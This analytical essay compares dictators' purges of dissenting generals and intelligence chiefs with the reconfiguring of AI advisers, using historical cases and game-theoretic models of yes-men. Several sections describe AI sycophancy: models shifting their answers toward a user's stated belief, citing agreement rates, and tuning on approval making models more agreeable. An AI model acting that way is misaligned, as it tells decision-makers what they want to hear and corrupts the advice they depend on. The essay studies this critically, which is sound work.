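# Rulers who purge dissenting generals and intelligence chiefs, and whether changing an AI adviser is the same act

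## What a purge of advisers is, and what changing an AI adviser means

In September 1938 Adolf Hitler was preparing to attack Czechoslovakia. Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army's General Staff, had argued in memoranda since May that Britain and France would fight and that Germany would lose. He left his post in August, and Hitler asked him to keep the resignation secret. The war minister, the army commander and the foreign minister had raised similar doubts in November 1937, and all three were out of office by February 1938.

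A purge is the removal of officials by dismissal, arrest or killing because the ruler distrusts them, whether or not they have disagreed with him. According to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, some scholars reserve the word for removals that end in jail or death, while others count dismissals too. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles. The wider definition makes sense for the question of advice, because dismissal removes a general from the war council just as death does, though a killing presumably frightens his colleagues more. The ruler's distrust distinguishes a purge from a reshuffle, so a general who leaves at the age limit has not been purged. Beck is a borderline case. He resigned, and Hitler promised him a field command in return for his silence but then put him on the retired list.

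The cases come from four rulers. Joseph Stalin had thousands of Soviet officers arrested or shot in 1937–38, then ignored warnings of the German invasion of June 1941. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* (Goldring and Matthews) counts him among the frequent purgers. Hitler removed the leadership of the German army in February 1938, nineteen months before he invaded Poland. The advisers of Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979 to 2003, were afraid to bring him bad news. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has removed most of his high command while his army buys AI decision tools. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) counts two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, as still filled after 33 party expulsions on 29 October 2026.

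### The grounds, and why dissent can go with any of them

Rulers purge on three usual grounds, and in practice the grounds run into one another.

The most obvious reason for a purge is open dissent. Some rulers remove advisers for telling them that a plan or belief of theirs is wrong.

An official suspected of disloyalty is judged by what he might do, whatever he has said. Ketchley and Wenig studied this in Egypt, where a group of junior officers known as the Free Officers seized power in 1952. They built one index of how threatening each official was at the time of the coup and another of how competent he was. The Free Officers went first for the most threatening men, regardless of their other characteristics. After adjusting for threat, Ketchley and Wenig found that the new rulers had kept competent officials.

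Corruption, real or alleged, is the reason China's leadership gives most visibly for its purges. Its highest-ranking uniformed officer, Zhang Youxia, came under investigation in January 2026 for "suspected serious violations of discipline and law", as CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reports, and lost his seat on the state commission in August. When the party expelled him, the authorities accused him of taking massive bribes for promotions, forming cliques and being disloyal to the party, according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*. Analysts cited in Business Standard's *Zhang Youxia, top Chinese general purged after 'serious violations of law'* (2026) see political loyalty as the aim of the anti-corruption drive. The charges of corruption and disloyalty could both be true, because a general who sells promotions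 also gains a following among the officers who buy them.

One reason a ruler can lose dissent when he purges on some other ground is that the dissenters may be among those removed. Hitler removed Werner von Blomberg, the war minister, over his marriage to a former prostitute, and Werner von Fritsch, the army commander, with false allegations of homosexuality. Neither charge concerned war plans. Yet according to *Werner von Fritsch Reflects*, in the collection German History in Documents and Images, these two men and the foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, were the ones who had thought the plans dangerously hasty, and all three had lost their posts by 4 February 1938.

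A purge also affects the officials who remain, because they see who has fallen and have to guess why. A Chinese general who reads that a colleague took bribes, and who knows of others who took bribes and kept their posts, has reason to wonder why this one was purged, and he loses little by being cautious. He can also see who rises, such as Zhang Shengmin, a former political commissar who has led the purges and now has a seat on the Politburo, the party's leading council (Wright 2026, *China's Military Purges Accelerate*, citing a New York Times report).

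The damage from a purge depends on whom the ruler removes and on what the survivors conclude from it. A ruler who removes only flatterers loses no dissent. An officer who bought his rank has his own reasons to hide the condition of his units, so an honest drive against corruption could even improve the information that reaches the ruler.

### What an adviser who can say no provides

An adviser who can say no gives a ruler information, may refuse to carry out an order, and sends a signal to other people when he resigns or loses his post. A ruler can lose one of these functions and keep the others.

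The meeting of 5 November 1937, at which Hitler set out his plans for war, is a good example of advisers giving a ruler information. He told his service chiefs and his foreign minister, Neurath, that he might move against Austria and Czechoslovakia as early as 1938 if France were at war with Italy, and that Britain would almost certainly stay out. His adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, recorded their replies in *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*. Fritsch estimated that a war with Italy would hold only about twenty French divisions in the Alps, leaving France strong enough to invade the Rhineland. The generals added that Germany's western fortifications had insignificant value and that the four motorised divisions meant for the west could hardly move. Neurath doubted that a Mediterranean war was as near as Hitler assumed.

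The objections in Hossbach's minutes are about numbers, dates and how other governments were likely to act, not about conquest itself. A ruler can use such information even if he doesn't care about his advisers' scruples. Hitler disregarded it, answering that he was convinced Britain would not take part.

Refusal matters at that point because a ruler who has dismissed an objection still needs people to draw up the orders. In May 1937 Beck refused to prepare an invasion of Austria, arguing that it might start a world war before Germany was ready. (In early 1938, once he believed that no war would follow, he drew up the orders quickly.) The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Paths Leading to July 20, 1944* recounts that when his memoranda over Czechoslovakia had no effect, he called on the generals to resign together, in vain. He resigned alone, and General Franz Halder took over the General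 Staff. A ruler can replace one general, but he might be unable to carry out the campaign if a dozen resigned on the same day.

A resignation can also warn other officers, foreign governments and the public, who have never seen the plans, that a professional who has seen them thinks they are bad, but only if they hear of it. Hitler kept Beck's resignation secret. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *The German Army* (1938), a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, officials denied the rumour that Beck had resigned during the Czech crisis and announced his retirement only on 31 October 1938, a month after the crisis had ended. *General Beck Goes*, a press report from the end of that year, describes his warnings as "no longer secret", but by then it was too late for the warning to affect any decision.

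Dismissing a general can also discourage dissent. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that when a regime purges high-ranking officers, it shows its opponents that it can identify and remove powerful people, which could deter later unrest. So the departure of one general may encourage other doubters or frighten them, and a ruler who controls the announcement has considerable influence over which happens.

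### Decision quality and outcome

To tell whether purges make rulers decide worse, we need to measure the quality of their decisions separately from the outcomes. Decision quality is how well a decision fits the information the ruler could have had when he made it.

Suppose a general marches a column across a frozen lake after his engineers measure the ice and tell him it will not bear the weight. The night turns colder than forecast, so the ice holds and the column gets across. He made a bad decision and got a good result, and if he concludes from the result that the decision was sound, he could drown his men by doing the same thing the following winter.

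Because the definition includes information a ruler "could have had", a ruler whose staff no longer dare to report thin ice cannot plead that nobody told him. He could have had the report if he had not frightened them. If the definition counted only the reports he received, he could improve his record by arranging to know less.

Real cases are harder to judge than the frozen lake. Beck expected Britain and France to fight for Czechoslovakia in 1938. At Munich, at the end of September, they agreed to hand its German-speaking borderlands to Hitler, who had said ten months earlier that both had probably written the Czechs off. Hitler was right about that, and Beck was wrong. Most of Beck's fellow generals also thought the war highly risky, though they found his arguments flawed. Whether Hitler decided well depends on what grounds he had for his confidence in the summer of 1938 and what Germany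 stood to lose if he was mistaken, neither of which can be judged from the outcome at Munich.

### The AI adviser and the ways to change it

An AI adviser is a language model that a decision-maker or his staff consult for assessments and recommendations. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Reconfiguration is a change to the adviser's instructions, sources, training or underlying model, made by whoever controls the adviser. The controller may be the ruler's own office, a ministry or the company that supplies the system.

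Suppose a staff asks its AI adviser every morning whether two neighbouring powers would join a war. The easiest way to change the adviser is to edit its instructions, the standing text that the model receives before each question and that the staff may never see. If the controller adds a sentence saying that the neighbours' neutrality is a settled assumption, the adviser may stop discussing it in its assessments.

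A controller can change an AI adviser's sources without changing its instructions. Many such systems look up documents before they answer, and the controller decides which documents are available. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that this choice could matter. In its experiments, when a prompt contained a claim from an apparently reliable source that contradicted the user's stated belief, the models' answers more often followed the source over the user. An embassy dispatch reporting mobilisation in a neighbouring country could therefore lead the adviser to contradict staff who believe otherwise, as a human dissenter might. If the controller deletes the dispatch, the adviser may stop disagreeing, and the staff will see only that it now shares their view.

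Further training alters the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its replies. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that when the target is people's approval, agreement often scores better than disagreement, so the tuning gradually makes the model more agreeable. Earlier evaluations that it cites found that larger models and more of this training can make the tendency stronger. A ruler's staff could unintentionally produce the same result by marking each answer out of ten. Correcting the tendency also has risks. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes finding and pruning a tiny set of weights that supports deference to the user in open-source models, but cautions that such interventions could make models less responsive to anything in their context.

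Lastly, the controller can replace the model with another while keeping the same name and screen. Of the four changes, this looks most like dismissing an officer and appointing his successor, except that an officer's colleagues notice he has been replaced.

Developers and their customers routinely make all these changes to correct errors or save money. Unlike reconfiguration, a purge is defined partly by its motive, so the changes that invite comparison with a purge are those a controller makes because he disliked the answers.

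### Sycophancy

An AI adviser can also drift into agreement without anyone deciding that it should. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to favour what its user already believes or wants over what the evidence supports. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy, all of which must hold: the user signals a belief or preference, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift sacrifices independent judgement or needed correction. A minister who writes that he is confident the neighbours will stay neutral has given such a signal. If the evidence supports him, a reply that agrees is not sycophantic, even if its tone is courteous. A reply that lists only the facts on his side can meet all three conditions even if every fact is true.

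It is also not sycophancy when a model changes its answer because the user has given a good reason. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* describes models as revising their answers when new information enters the conversation, and as failing when they give a user's bare assertion more weight than it warrants. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a simple statement of opinion drew agreement with incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average across seven model families, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Those rates will have shifted with newer models, and they come from questions with known answers, unlike the question of how a war will go.

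The tendency to agree with the user can enter before the model starts its reply. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that systems that retrieve documents favor material that fits the perspective in the query, so a minister who asks for evidence of neutrality is likely to get it. According to *Institutional AI*, once a model has inferred the user's stance, it may also overstate its confidence in that stance. If it does, a minister who asks how sure the adviser is will get an inflated estimate of how likely his own opinion is to be right.

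## The view that purges blind the ruler

Political scientists often explain the blunders of rulers who purge by saying that these rulers no longer knew what their own officials knew. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma. Putkaradze (2023) summarises it in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, writing that a dictator never learns the true state of his country because the people who inform him have reasons to flatter him.

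Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* gives the broadest version of the argument. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, set up outposts on land disputed with China in 1961, partly because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that Chinese deployments would make the outposts impossible to hold. Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965, although several American war games had forecast that escalation would not make North Vietnam end its support for the insurgency in the South. Jost argues that in both cases people inside the state had the knowledge, but the rules for consulting officials kept it from the leader. He calculates that since 1945 states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they started.

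Nehru and Johnson led democracies, and Jost's explanation concerns rules of consultation, so a leader can evidently lose touch with his officials without a purge. But a purge could cut him off from them faster and more thoroughly, because it also frightens the officials who keep their posts.

### How bad news gets lost

Suppose a ruler plans to seize a neighbouring province in two weeks, and his chief of supply tells him the railways can deliver only enough ammunition for five days of fighting. The ruler dismisses him.

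The ruler then appoints a successor who has praised the plan. The successor may be less able than his predecessor, since a ruler who fears betrayal may put loyalty first. He doesn't need to lie to tell the ruler that the province will fall in five days, since a ruler who selects for agreement will tend to find people who sincerely believe such things.

The railway officers who produced the original figure still have their jobs. They know that their chief lost his post after reporting it. They may not know whether the report was the reason, but keeping quiet seems safer than repeating the figure. This is the silencing effect, the tendency of advisers who survive a purge to withhold bad news. Some of them may also stop collecting it. Jost argues that when a leader shuts officials out of his decisions, they lose the motive to search for information and build expertise, because their work will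 not influence what he does. After a few years, the officers might not know how much ammunition the railways can carry.

Each level of the hierarchy can also soften a report a little. The depot commander writes that he has ammunition for five days. His superior adds that there could be more if engineers repair the northern line. The ministry writes that supply is adequate, subject to repairs, and the ruler reads in a summary that supply is adequate. Officials in another department might catch the change if they could see the original report. Jost finds that leaders get better information when departments can check one another's reporting than when each reports separately.

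After the purge, the ruler asks his war council for objections, and nobody offers any. He may be more confident than he was before, because all eight experienced men now agree with him, and previously one member did not.

Putkaradze gives a reason why the deception tends to last even when events go badly. If the harvest falls 20 million tonnes short of the plan and officials hide 15 million of the shortfall, the ruler responds as if he were 5 million tonnes short. The next year, an official who wanted to be honest would have to report a sudden collapse and explain it without admitting that last year's figure was false. So he keeps the old lie and adds to it if the harvest is bad again.

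Putkaradze turns this into equations in which the ruler corrects only the part of the shortfall he can see, while random shocks such as bad weather keep pushing the country off its planned course. In the model, the ruler has effective control for a few months to a year. The country then slowly deteriorates over many years while he still thinks his government is doing reasonably well. Much of this follows from the assumption that deception never decreases. When Putkaradze lets advisers retreat from small lies, the system becomes more stable. He also fits the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but thirteen years of one country's harvests can't show that deception caused the problems.

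### A war decided on filtered advice

A simple example shows how much the ruler could lose from the silence. Suppose a war has a 0.4 probability of success. Success is worth +100 to the ruler, failure −150, and staying at peace 0. With no advice, the war is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 150 = −50 on average, so the ruler should stay at peace.

Suppose the ruler now has an adviser who correctly predicts the war's outcome 80 per cent of the time. The adviser correctly expects failure in 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of cases and wrongly expects it in 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Heeding a correct warning spares the ruler a loss of 150, while heeding a wrong one makes him miss a gain of 100. If the adviser passes on every warning, the warnings are therefore worth 0.48 × 150 − 0.08 × 100 = 64. If he passes on only a share h of them, they are worth 64h.

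A ruler who trusts this adviser attacks unless he hears a warning, so his expected payoff is −50 + 64h. That is 14 if the adviser passes on everything (h = 1) and −50 if the adviser never warns him (h = 0). When h is below 50/64, or about 0.78, the ruler would do better with no adviser.

| Share of warnings passed on (h) | Chance of success when the ruler hears no warning | Value to a ruler who trusts the adviser | Value to a ruler who knows h |
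|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 14 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.78 | 60% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −18 | 0 |
| 0 | 40% | −50 | 0 |

The trusting ruler misinterprets silence. The war is worth fighting only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. When an honest adviser raises no objection, the chance is 73 per cent and the ruler is right to attack. When the adviser never objects to anything, his silence carries no information and the chance is still 40 per cent.

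More advisers can make this worse. If three honest advisers, who judge independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time, raise no objection, the ruler should put the chance of success at almost 98 per cent. If all three are silent out of fear, the chance is still 40 per cent, but a ruler who mistakes their silence for agreement will be more confident than he would have been with one frightened adviser.

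The example also shows why light editing at each level matters. If a warning has to pass through three officials and each stops one warning in ten, about 73 per cent of warnings get through. That is below the break-even share of 78 per cent, so the ruler would do better with no advice.

A ruler who knows h is much safer. When h is too low he can ignore the adviser and stay at peace, so he never does worse than 0. A purge that silences his adviser completely costs him the 14 that honest advice was worth. The same purge costs the trusting ruler 64, and 50 of that comes from treating silence as approval. So most of the harm comes from not knowing that the advice has been emptied. (This holds when the silencing is severe. It stops being true once h is above about 0.56, and above 0.78 knowing h makes no difference at all.)

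This depends on the ruler staying at peace without advice. If the war's chance of success were 0.7, an uninformed ruler would attack, with an expected payoff of 25, and honest warnings would raise that to 47. An adviser who never warned would leave him at 25, no worse off than with no adviser. Silence does the most damage when it leads a ruler to start a war he would otherwise have avoided.

I think a ruler may not know h even though he ordered the purge himself. He probably believes that he removed traitors or fools, and if so, the agreement of the remaining advisers looks to him like the agreement of sound men. He can't count the warnings that his advisers suppress. He also starts wars too rarely to learn from experience how often their silence was justified.

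Discounting the advice protects the ruler from false reassurance, but it can also lead him to ignore a true warning. In the extreme case, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the listener rationally ignores them. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2025), a synthesis of other people's research, explains the source of this idea, a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In the model, the adviser's messages become less precise as his interests diverge from the listener's, until they are unrelated to the truth. The adviser then gains nothing by becoming honest, because the listener is ignoring him anyway.

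### Why subordinates conform without terror

In the cases so far, advisers kept quiet because they were afraid. Economists have also found reasons for subordinates to agree with their superiors in ordinary firms, where the worst that can happen is a poor evaluation. The classic paper is Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993).

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model simply. A boss wants to estimate some quantity, such as the number of divisions a neighbour could mobilise. A subordinate can make an estimate that becomes more accurate the harder he works. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, the boss can reward good work only by paying the subordinate more when their estimates are close.

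This does encourage effort, because a careful estimate is more likely than a careless one to be close to another estimate of the same thing. But it also rewards the subordinate for finding out what the boss thinks. If his evidence points to forty divisions and he has gathered that the boss expects twenty, he may do better by reporting thirty. He would do so because of how the boss judges him, not because he is a coward or a flatterer by temperament.

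The boss could remove the temptation by not tying pay to the evaluation, but then the subordinate has less reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that firms may accept this and give up incentive contracts to keep their workers honest. He also expects decision-making to become more centralised when subordinates want to conform. This could isolate a ruler further, because the less he can learn from his officials, the more reason he has to decide alone.

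The conditions that produce yes-men in these models fit decisions about war fairly well. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion conform when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards. A ruler who has decided that his neighbours are weak has a strong opinion, and he won't get much evidence about it until the fighting starts.

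Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, model a manager who announces her opinion and tends to favour workers who share it. The worker's best report is a weighted average of his opinion and hers. Her opinion gets more weight the more her evaluation affects his pay, and less when the firm penalises her more heavily for favouritism. They also cite an experiment by Robin and colleagues in which many workers reported opinions closer to the manager's, and low performers tended to revise theirs more. Nobody penalises a dictator for favouritism, and his evaluation can decide a career, so the model implies that his officials' reports will be close to his view.

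A subordinate may also hold back bad news about his own work. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, show that a superior can obtain an early warning about a project at no cost only if she won't intervene in a way that affects the outcome. Intervening makes the result, and therefore the subordinate's reward, depend less on his original effort. A ruler has no use for a warning he won't act on, but a general who reports that his invasion force won't be ready may see the operation he hoped would make his reputation cancelled.

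Overcoming Bias raises one objection to applying this work to rulers. The boss in Prendergast's model should hide his opinion for as long as possible so that subordinates have to do their own research, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Overcoming Bias suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that they have superiors who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Dominance seems the more natural explanation for a dictator. At the meeting of November 1937, Hitler set out his plans before his generals replied.

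Conformity is also avoidable, at least in theory. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can make a worker both work hard and report truthfully. I doubt this helps a dictator much. A court can make a firm honour its contracts, but a ruler can break a promise not to punish bad news, and his generals know this. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, argue that autocracies do worse in war than democracies because a commitment problem prevents the autocrats' generals from using their expertise on the battlefield.

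Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person may defy an instruction so that others will think he is capable. An ambitious officer might do this under a ruler who promotes talent, but he could be anxious to avoid looking capable under one who has just purged his most capable generals.

### Whether the ruler would have listened

The strongest objection to the view that purges blind the ruler is that a ruler may ignore good advice, as Hitler did with the objections he heard in November 1937. If a ruler would have attacked anyway, the advisers' later silence did not cause the attack.

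In the numerical example, a ruler who attacks whatever anyone tells him expects −50 whether his adviser is honest or silent. The trusting ruler with a silent adviser also expects −50. So if we know only that a ruler purged his advisers, started a war and lost it, we can't tell whether he was blind or stubborn.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. PRIO's *Why Putin is Losing* cites Jessica Weeks's research on wars from 1921 to 2007. She found that personalist dictators, who face little constraint from a party or an officer corps, lost 56 to 73 per cent of the wars they started. Democracies and autocracies with stronger elites lost 26 to 28 per cent. PRIO blames sycophantic advisers, among other things. But the figures compare types of regime and don't measure the advice rulers received. Personalist dictators may also lose because their armies fight badly or because they are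 more willing to take risks.

Radtke (2014), in *War is Bad Advice*, a set of slides on preliminary doctoral research, comes closer to measuring the advisers themselves. He collected data on 2,052 defence ministers between 1945 and 2000 and coded whether they were cronies of the leader. Crony ministers and purges were both associated with starting more military disputes. When he added them to the analysis, the separate effect of personalist rule almost disappeared, as we would expect if personalist rulers start more disputes because of whom they appoint and remove. The estimated effects are small, with each raising the probability of starting a dispute by at most 0.2 percentage points.

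Even a solid correlation between purges and war would not show that purges cause war by worsening the advice rulers get. An analysis in War on the Rocks describes two other mechanisms. A purge weakens the elites who could restrain or remove the leader, which makes war more likely, but it also weakens the army's ability to fight, which makes war less likely. A ruler whom nobody can restrain might start a war even when well informed.

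It would be better to look inside each government, for example by comparing what officials believed with what they reported to the ruler. If their diaries and early drafts are much gloomier than the reports he received, they were withholding bad news, but if he wrote angry comments in the margins of gloomy reports, the bad news was reaching him. A warning that got an adviser dismissed is weak evidence of blindness, because the ruler evidently heard it, and the view that purges blind him is mainly about the decisions that come afterwards.

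His earlier behaviour matters too. If he used to postpone or change his plans when his generals objected, and stopped doing so after a purge ended the objections, then he was probably someone who would have used the information. If he overruled them every time, it's hard to see what he lost when they fell silent. (He might still have lost their refusal to carry out his plans, but that is a different function of advisers.)

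A warning from a source the purge could not reach, such as a foreign government, also helps test this view. A ruler who ignores it may be stubborn, or he may have learned to distrust everything he hears, perhaps because his own officials have shaded their reports for years, so we need to know the reasons he gave. If he told a foreign ambassador that all his generals agreed with him, he was treating their silence as evidence, as the view predicts. If he said that generals always exaggerate the danger, he would probably have dismissed an honest report as well.

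Finally, we can look at what the ruler did once he could no longer avoid the truth. If he cancels an offensive the day after he learns how little ammunition he has, he would probably have cancelled it earlier if someone had told him. In an interview published by the University of Pennsylvania, a scholar describes Vladimir Putin as surrounded by too many yes-men before he invaded Ukraine in 2022, but says only that more information might have made him more cautious. By that October his army had lost much of the ground it took in the first weeks, and he responded by mobilising more men. That doesn't settle what he would have done with better information in February, because withdrawing after an invasion has drawbacks that calling it off beforehand does not.

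## The view that purges are the price of staying in power

A ruler may know that a purge will worsen the advice he gets and order it anyway, because the officials who understand his position best are also well placed to overthrow him. If so, he accepts worse decisions in return for safety. *Purging Militaries*, which describes a dataset of 1,007 military purges under authoritarian rule between 1965 and 2005, reports that about three-quarters of the dictators who lose power lose it in a coup.

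Suppose a ruler has to choose a chief of secret police. One candidate can tell from a few intercepted letters which regiments would follow a rebel general, and the other can't. The more capable candidate would be much better at stopping a coup, but he would also know sooner if one was going to succeed, and could join it in time. Rulers face this loyalty–competence trade-off when the advisers best able to inform them are also best able to betray them.

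### The dictator and his vizier

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler's choice between competent and loyal subordinates (a vizier was a Muslim ruler's chief minister). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of this trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin explains that competent subordinates recognise a leader's weaknesses and change sides sooner, so dictators generally prefer less competent and more loyal ones. This preference grows stronger as the ruler's hold on power weakens and as he worries more about what will happen to him if he loses it.

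Sonin thought the model explained Russian appointments of the time, including election commissioners who, he wrote, lacked basic mathematical skills. He also used it to explain why several ministers had publicly opposed a law that members of parliament accepted in silence. He argued that ministers have more responsibility, so the ruler can't risk having ministers who are excessively loyal and incompetent. That is plausible, but a theory that explains both silence and public opposition after the fact is hard to prove wrong.

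The 2011 model covers a single contest for power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models rulers who face many contests and whose advisers can both raise false alarms and miss real threats.

In each period the ruler is vulnerable with probability q, but he doesn't know whether he is. He can choose a safe policy, which costs him C and protects him completely, or a risky policy, which costs nothing but brings him down if he is vulnerable. For example, the safe policy could be to keep subsidizing bread, and the risky policy could be to stop.

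The ruler appoints an adviser to find out which he needs. The adviser's competence θ is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, and it ranges from one half, no better than a coin toss, to 1. He earns a wage w if he reports honestly. If he lies and the ruler survives, the ruler inflicts a punishment π. If the ruler falls, the opposition pays the adviser a reward R, whose size only the adviser knows in advance.

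An adviser who thinks the ruler is safe has no reason to say otherwise. He is tempted to lie only when he sees a sign of weakness. If he passes it on, the ruler keeps paying for bread and survives. If he says that all is well, the ruler cuts the bread and, if he really is vulnerable, loses power. The advisers in the previous section kept bad news from the ruler because they were afraid of him, whereas this one does so because he hopes to profit from the ruler's fall. (An AI adviser expects no reward from the next regime, though the people who control it might.)

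### Why only the competent adviser betrays

Take a ruler who is vulnerable 30 per cent of the time, so q = 0.3. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who has seen a sign of weakness should put the probability that the ruler is vulnerable at

qθ / (qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ)).

For an able adviser with θ = 0.95, this is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 89 per cent. For a mediocre one with θ = 0.6, it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 39 per cent. The mediocre adviser has seen the same sign, but he knows he often misreads such signs, so he still thinks the ruler is more likely safe than not.

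If the wage is 1, the punishment 1 and the reward 3, lying is worth more than the wage only if the ruler is more than 50 per cent likely to be vulnerable. The able adviser expects 0.89 × 3 − 0.11 × 1 = 2.56 from lying, which is more than his certain wage of 1, so he betrays the ruler. The mediocre adviser expects only 0.57 from lying and stays loyal. He has the same morals as the able adviser and would take the same bribe, but he can't tell when it is safe to. He would betray the ruler only for a reward above 4.11, while the able adviser would do so for anything above 1.25.

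The ruler has to choose between them without knowing what the opposition will offer. Suppose it offers 3 seven times in ten and 1 otherwise, and the ruler loses 25 if he adopts the safe policy. His stakes, meaning what he loses if he falls, could be 80 or 105. The table gives his chance of falling, his chance of losing the 25 to the safe policy, and his average loss.

| Adviser | Ruler falls | Ruler pays for the safe policy | Expected loss, stakes of 80 | Expected loss, stakes of 105 |
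|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and always honest | 1.5% | 32% | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Able, betrays for a reward of 3 | 21% | 10% | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Mediocre and loyal | 12% | 46% | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| None, always the safe policy | 0% | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| None, always the risky policy | 30% | 0% | 24 | 31.5 |

When the stakes are 80, the ruler does best to appoint the able adviser and accept the risk of treason, but when they are 105, he does better with the mediocre one. This illustrates the main result Egorov and Sonin prove for a single period, that the more a ruler has to lose, the less competent the adviser he chooses. The ruler loses 24.1, compared with the 9.6 he would lose if he could count on the able adviser's honesty.

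The numbers also raise a difficulty for the theory. When the ruler switches to the mediocre adviser, he chooses the wrong policy more often, about 40 per cent of the time instead of 22. But the additional mistakes are false alarms, in which he buys bread unnecessarily. The mistake that loses him his throne becomes rarer, falling from 21 to 12 per cent. That drop doesn't depend on my choice of numbers, since a ruler who cares more about survival will pick an adviser who makes his fall less likely. Egorov and Sonin nevertheless write that a less competent adviser raises the chance of a fatal mistake.

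To get from timid policies to a ruinous war, they need another step, which they describe in words but leave out of the equations. An adviser whom the ruler chose for his poor judgement about treason will also judge everything else poorly, including whether a neighbour will resist an invasion. They say that disasters such as Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and the attack on Ukraine came from this kind of failure, not from treason. That seems reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from the cases.

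### How killing rivals leads to worse advisers

In the 2026 model, the winner of each contest decides whether to kill the loser. If he does, he may rule unchallenged for a time. But he also gains a reputation as a killer, and a later winner will have every reason to kill him because he is too dangerous to spare. Since losing power now means losing his life, he appoints a less capable adviser. He can't undo his reputation, so he has nothing to lose by killing the next rival too. Egorov and Sonin call the result a degenerate autocracy, a regime that is both repressive and badly advised.

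In the paper's model, there is always an equilibrium in which rulers kill defeated rivals, because a ruler who expects to die if he falls gains nothing from mercy. For some parameter values, there is also a milder equilibrium in which rulers spare one another and can risk appointing abler advisers. The paper cites nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, as an example of losers surviving to return. A harsher penalty for losing makes the milder equilibrium possible in more cases, because a reputation for mercy is then worth more.

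A ruler with two advisers can risk appointing abler men than a ruler with one. In an extension of the model, an adviser who lies collects his reward only if the other has also seen the sign of weakness and lies too. Since he can't be sure of either, it takes a larger reward to make him betray the ruler. A ruler who reduces his council to a single trusted man loses this protection.

The model has no purge of advisers in the strict sense. Those killed are defeated rivals, and the ruler chooses a new adviser each period. The model explains why he would rather appoint a mediocre adviser than an able one. We can only infer that he would also remove an able adviser already in the post, which is riskier because a sitting general has troops.

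In a newer model that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the adviser himself is the potential usurper. An incompetent ruler may have no deputy, as was the case with Idi Amin of Uganda. Most rulers recruit someone moderately competent, such as Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov, while a highly capable ruler like Kemal Atatürk of Turkey can tolerate a highly capable deputy. A general who is safe for one ruler to appoint might therefore be a threat to a less capable ruler.

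### Putin's decision to invade Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin apply their theory to Putin's invasion of Ukraine. They write that over a quarter of a century he relied more and more on old personal connections and gave high-level government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. By their account, the invasion did great damage to his regime, and almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years of the war.

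The evidence about the advice Putin received is thinner. Egorov and Sonin call it anecdotal, and most of the sources they list for it are newspaper and magazine accounts from 2022 and early 2023. In a 2013 column, Sonin had already written that Putin's subordinates briefed him badly and in some cases lied to him, but he inferred this from Putin's answers at two news conferences. None of this evidence is a report or an early draft showing that officials expected the invasion to fail and told Putin something else.

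One of their claims suggests otherwise. They write that before the invasion, Putin ignored public and private advice from military and foreign-policy experts unless it fully supported his decision. If that is right, some experts did warn him, but he had already made up his mind. His decision would still be a poor one given the information he could have had, but not because he lacked competent advisers. He might have ignored an abler inner circle too. However, a ruler who has spent years surrounded by loyal friends may find it easier to dismiss an outside expert as a lone pessimist.

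The theory also implies a sequence of repression, then higher stakes, then worse advisers. Egorov and Sonin don't measure any of these for Putin over time. Comparing his security council in, say, 2004, 2014 and 2022 would test the theory better than the invasion does, because other explanations fit the invasion about as well.

### What a purge does to the chance of war

One of those explanations is that Putin no longer feared punishment for failure. Sudduth's War on the Rocks analysis, *Double-Edged Swords* (2026), explains how a purge can free a ruler from that fear while also weakening his army.

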